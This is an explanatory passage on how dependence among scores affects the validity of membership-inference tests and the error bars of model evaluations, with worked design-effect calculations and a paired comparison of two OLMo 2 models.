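A test can be valid even when a confidence interval from the same data is not. Suppose the scores of a suspect passage and 5,000 controls follow Kuchibhotla's sum Wᵢ = Xᵢ + Z, where every score includes the same random quantity Z. Adding Z to every score doesn't change the ranking, so the p-value is still valid. But the average control score also includes Z, and collecting more controls does not average it away. If Z accounts for half the variance, the design effect is 1 + 4,999 × 0.5, or about 2,500, and an ordinary confidence interval for the average is about 50 times too narrow.

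Similarly, the guarantee on the false-positive rate concerns an average over all the sets of controls a tester might have drawn, while any actual test uses one set. With 5,000 independent controls and a certified rate of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate that the true rate is between 0.032% and 0.205% for 95% of possible sets, and above the certified rate for 44% of them. This calculation requires independent scores, which they obtain by drawing passages at random within each date range. If the controls came in clusters, the true rate could vary much more from set to set.

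Independence also matters when someone combines the results for many documents. A test with an AUC of 0.6 is weak evidence about one document, but the owner of 100 documents could average their scores. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the average for members is about 3.6 standard errors from the average expected for non-members, which is strong evidence. If the documents share an author and their scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 4.8 and the difference is only 0.8 standard errors.

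Counting positive results can mislead in the same way. Suppose an owner tests 200 pages at α = 1%, and the model trained on none of them. The tests will produce two false positives on average, but if the pages follow one template and always score alike, there will usually be none and occasionally 200. Each page's p-value is valid, but 200 positive results would be no more convincing than one. Standard corrections for multiple tests don't remove the problem. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results, but the proof that Cooper and colleagues cite for it requires the tested non-members to be independent of one another.

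### Questions that share a passage

Tests of a model's abilities often contain clusters too, because several questions may refer to the same passage or source. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller (2024) recommends cluster-robust standard errors, treating each passage and its questions as one cluster. On popular tests, Miller found that these could be more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors. A threefold increase corresponds to a design effect of 9, so 9,000 questions would give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

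Tripling the standard error could change the conclusions of a safety study. O'Brien and colleagues' filter lowered multiple-choice scores by eight points, which is more than three standard errors if the questions are independent, but little more than one if the standard error is tripled. The true increase is likely to be smaller, because stand-alone factual questions probably overlap less than questions about a shared passage. Evaluators can estimate it by grouping the questions that test the same facts.

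When two models answer the same questions, the dependence between their scores helps the evaluator, because subtracting the scores question by question cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Cooper and colleagues did this with the 5,000 Wikipedia passages. The test detected memorisation in more passages for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 than for the 7-billion-parameter one, by 0.94 percentage points (95% interval 0.64 to 1.27). Treating the two results as unrelated samples would have more than doubled the margin of error, to about 0.7 points on either side. The differences can still be clustered, since a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong, so an evaluator should group the differences by passage after computing them.
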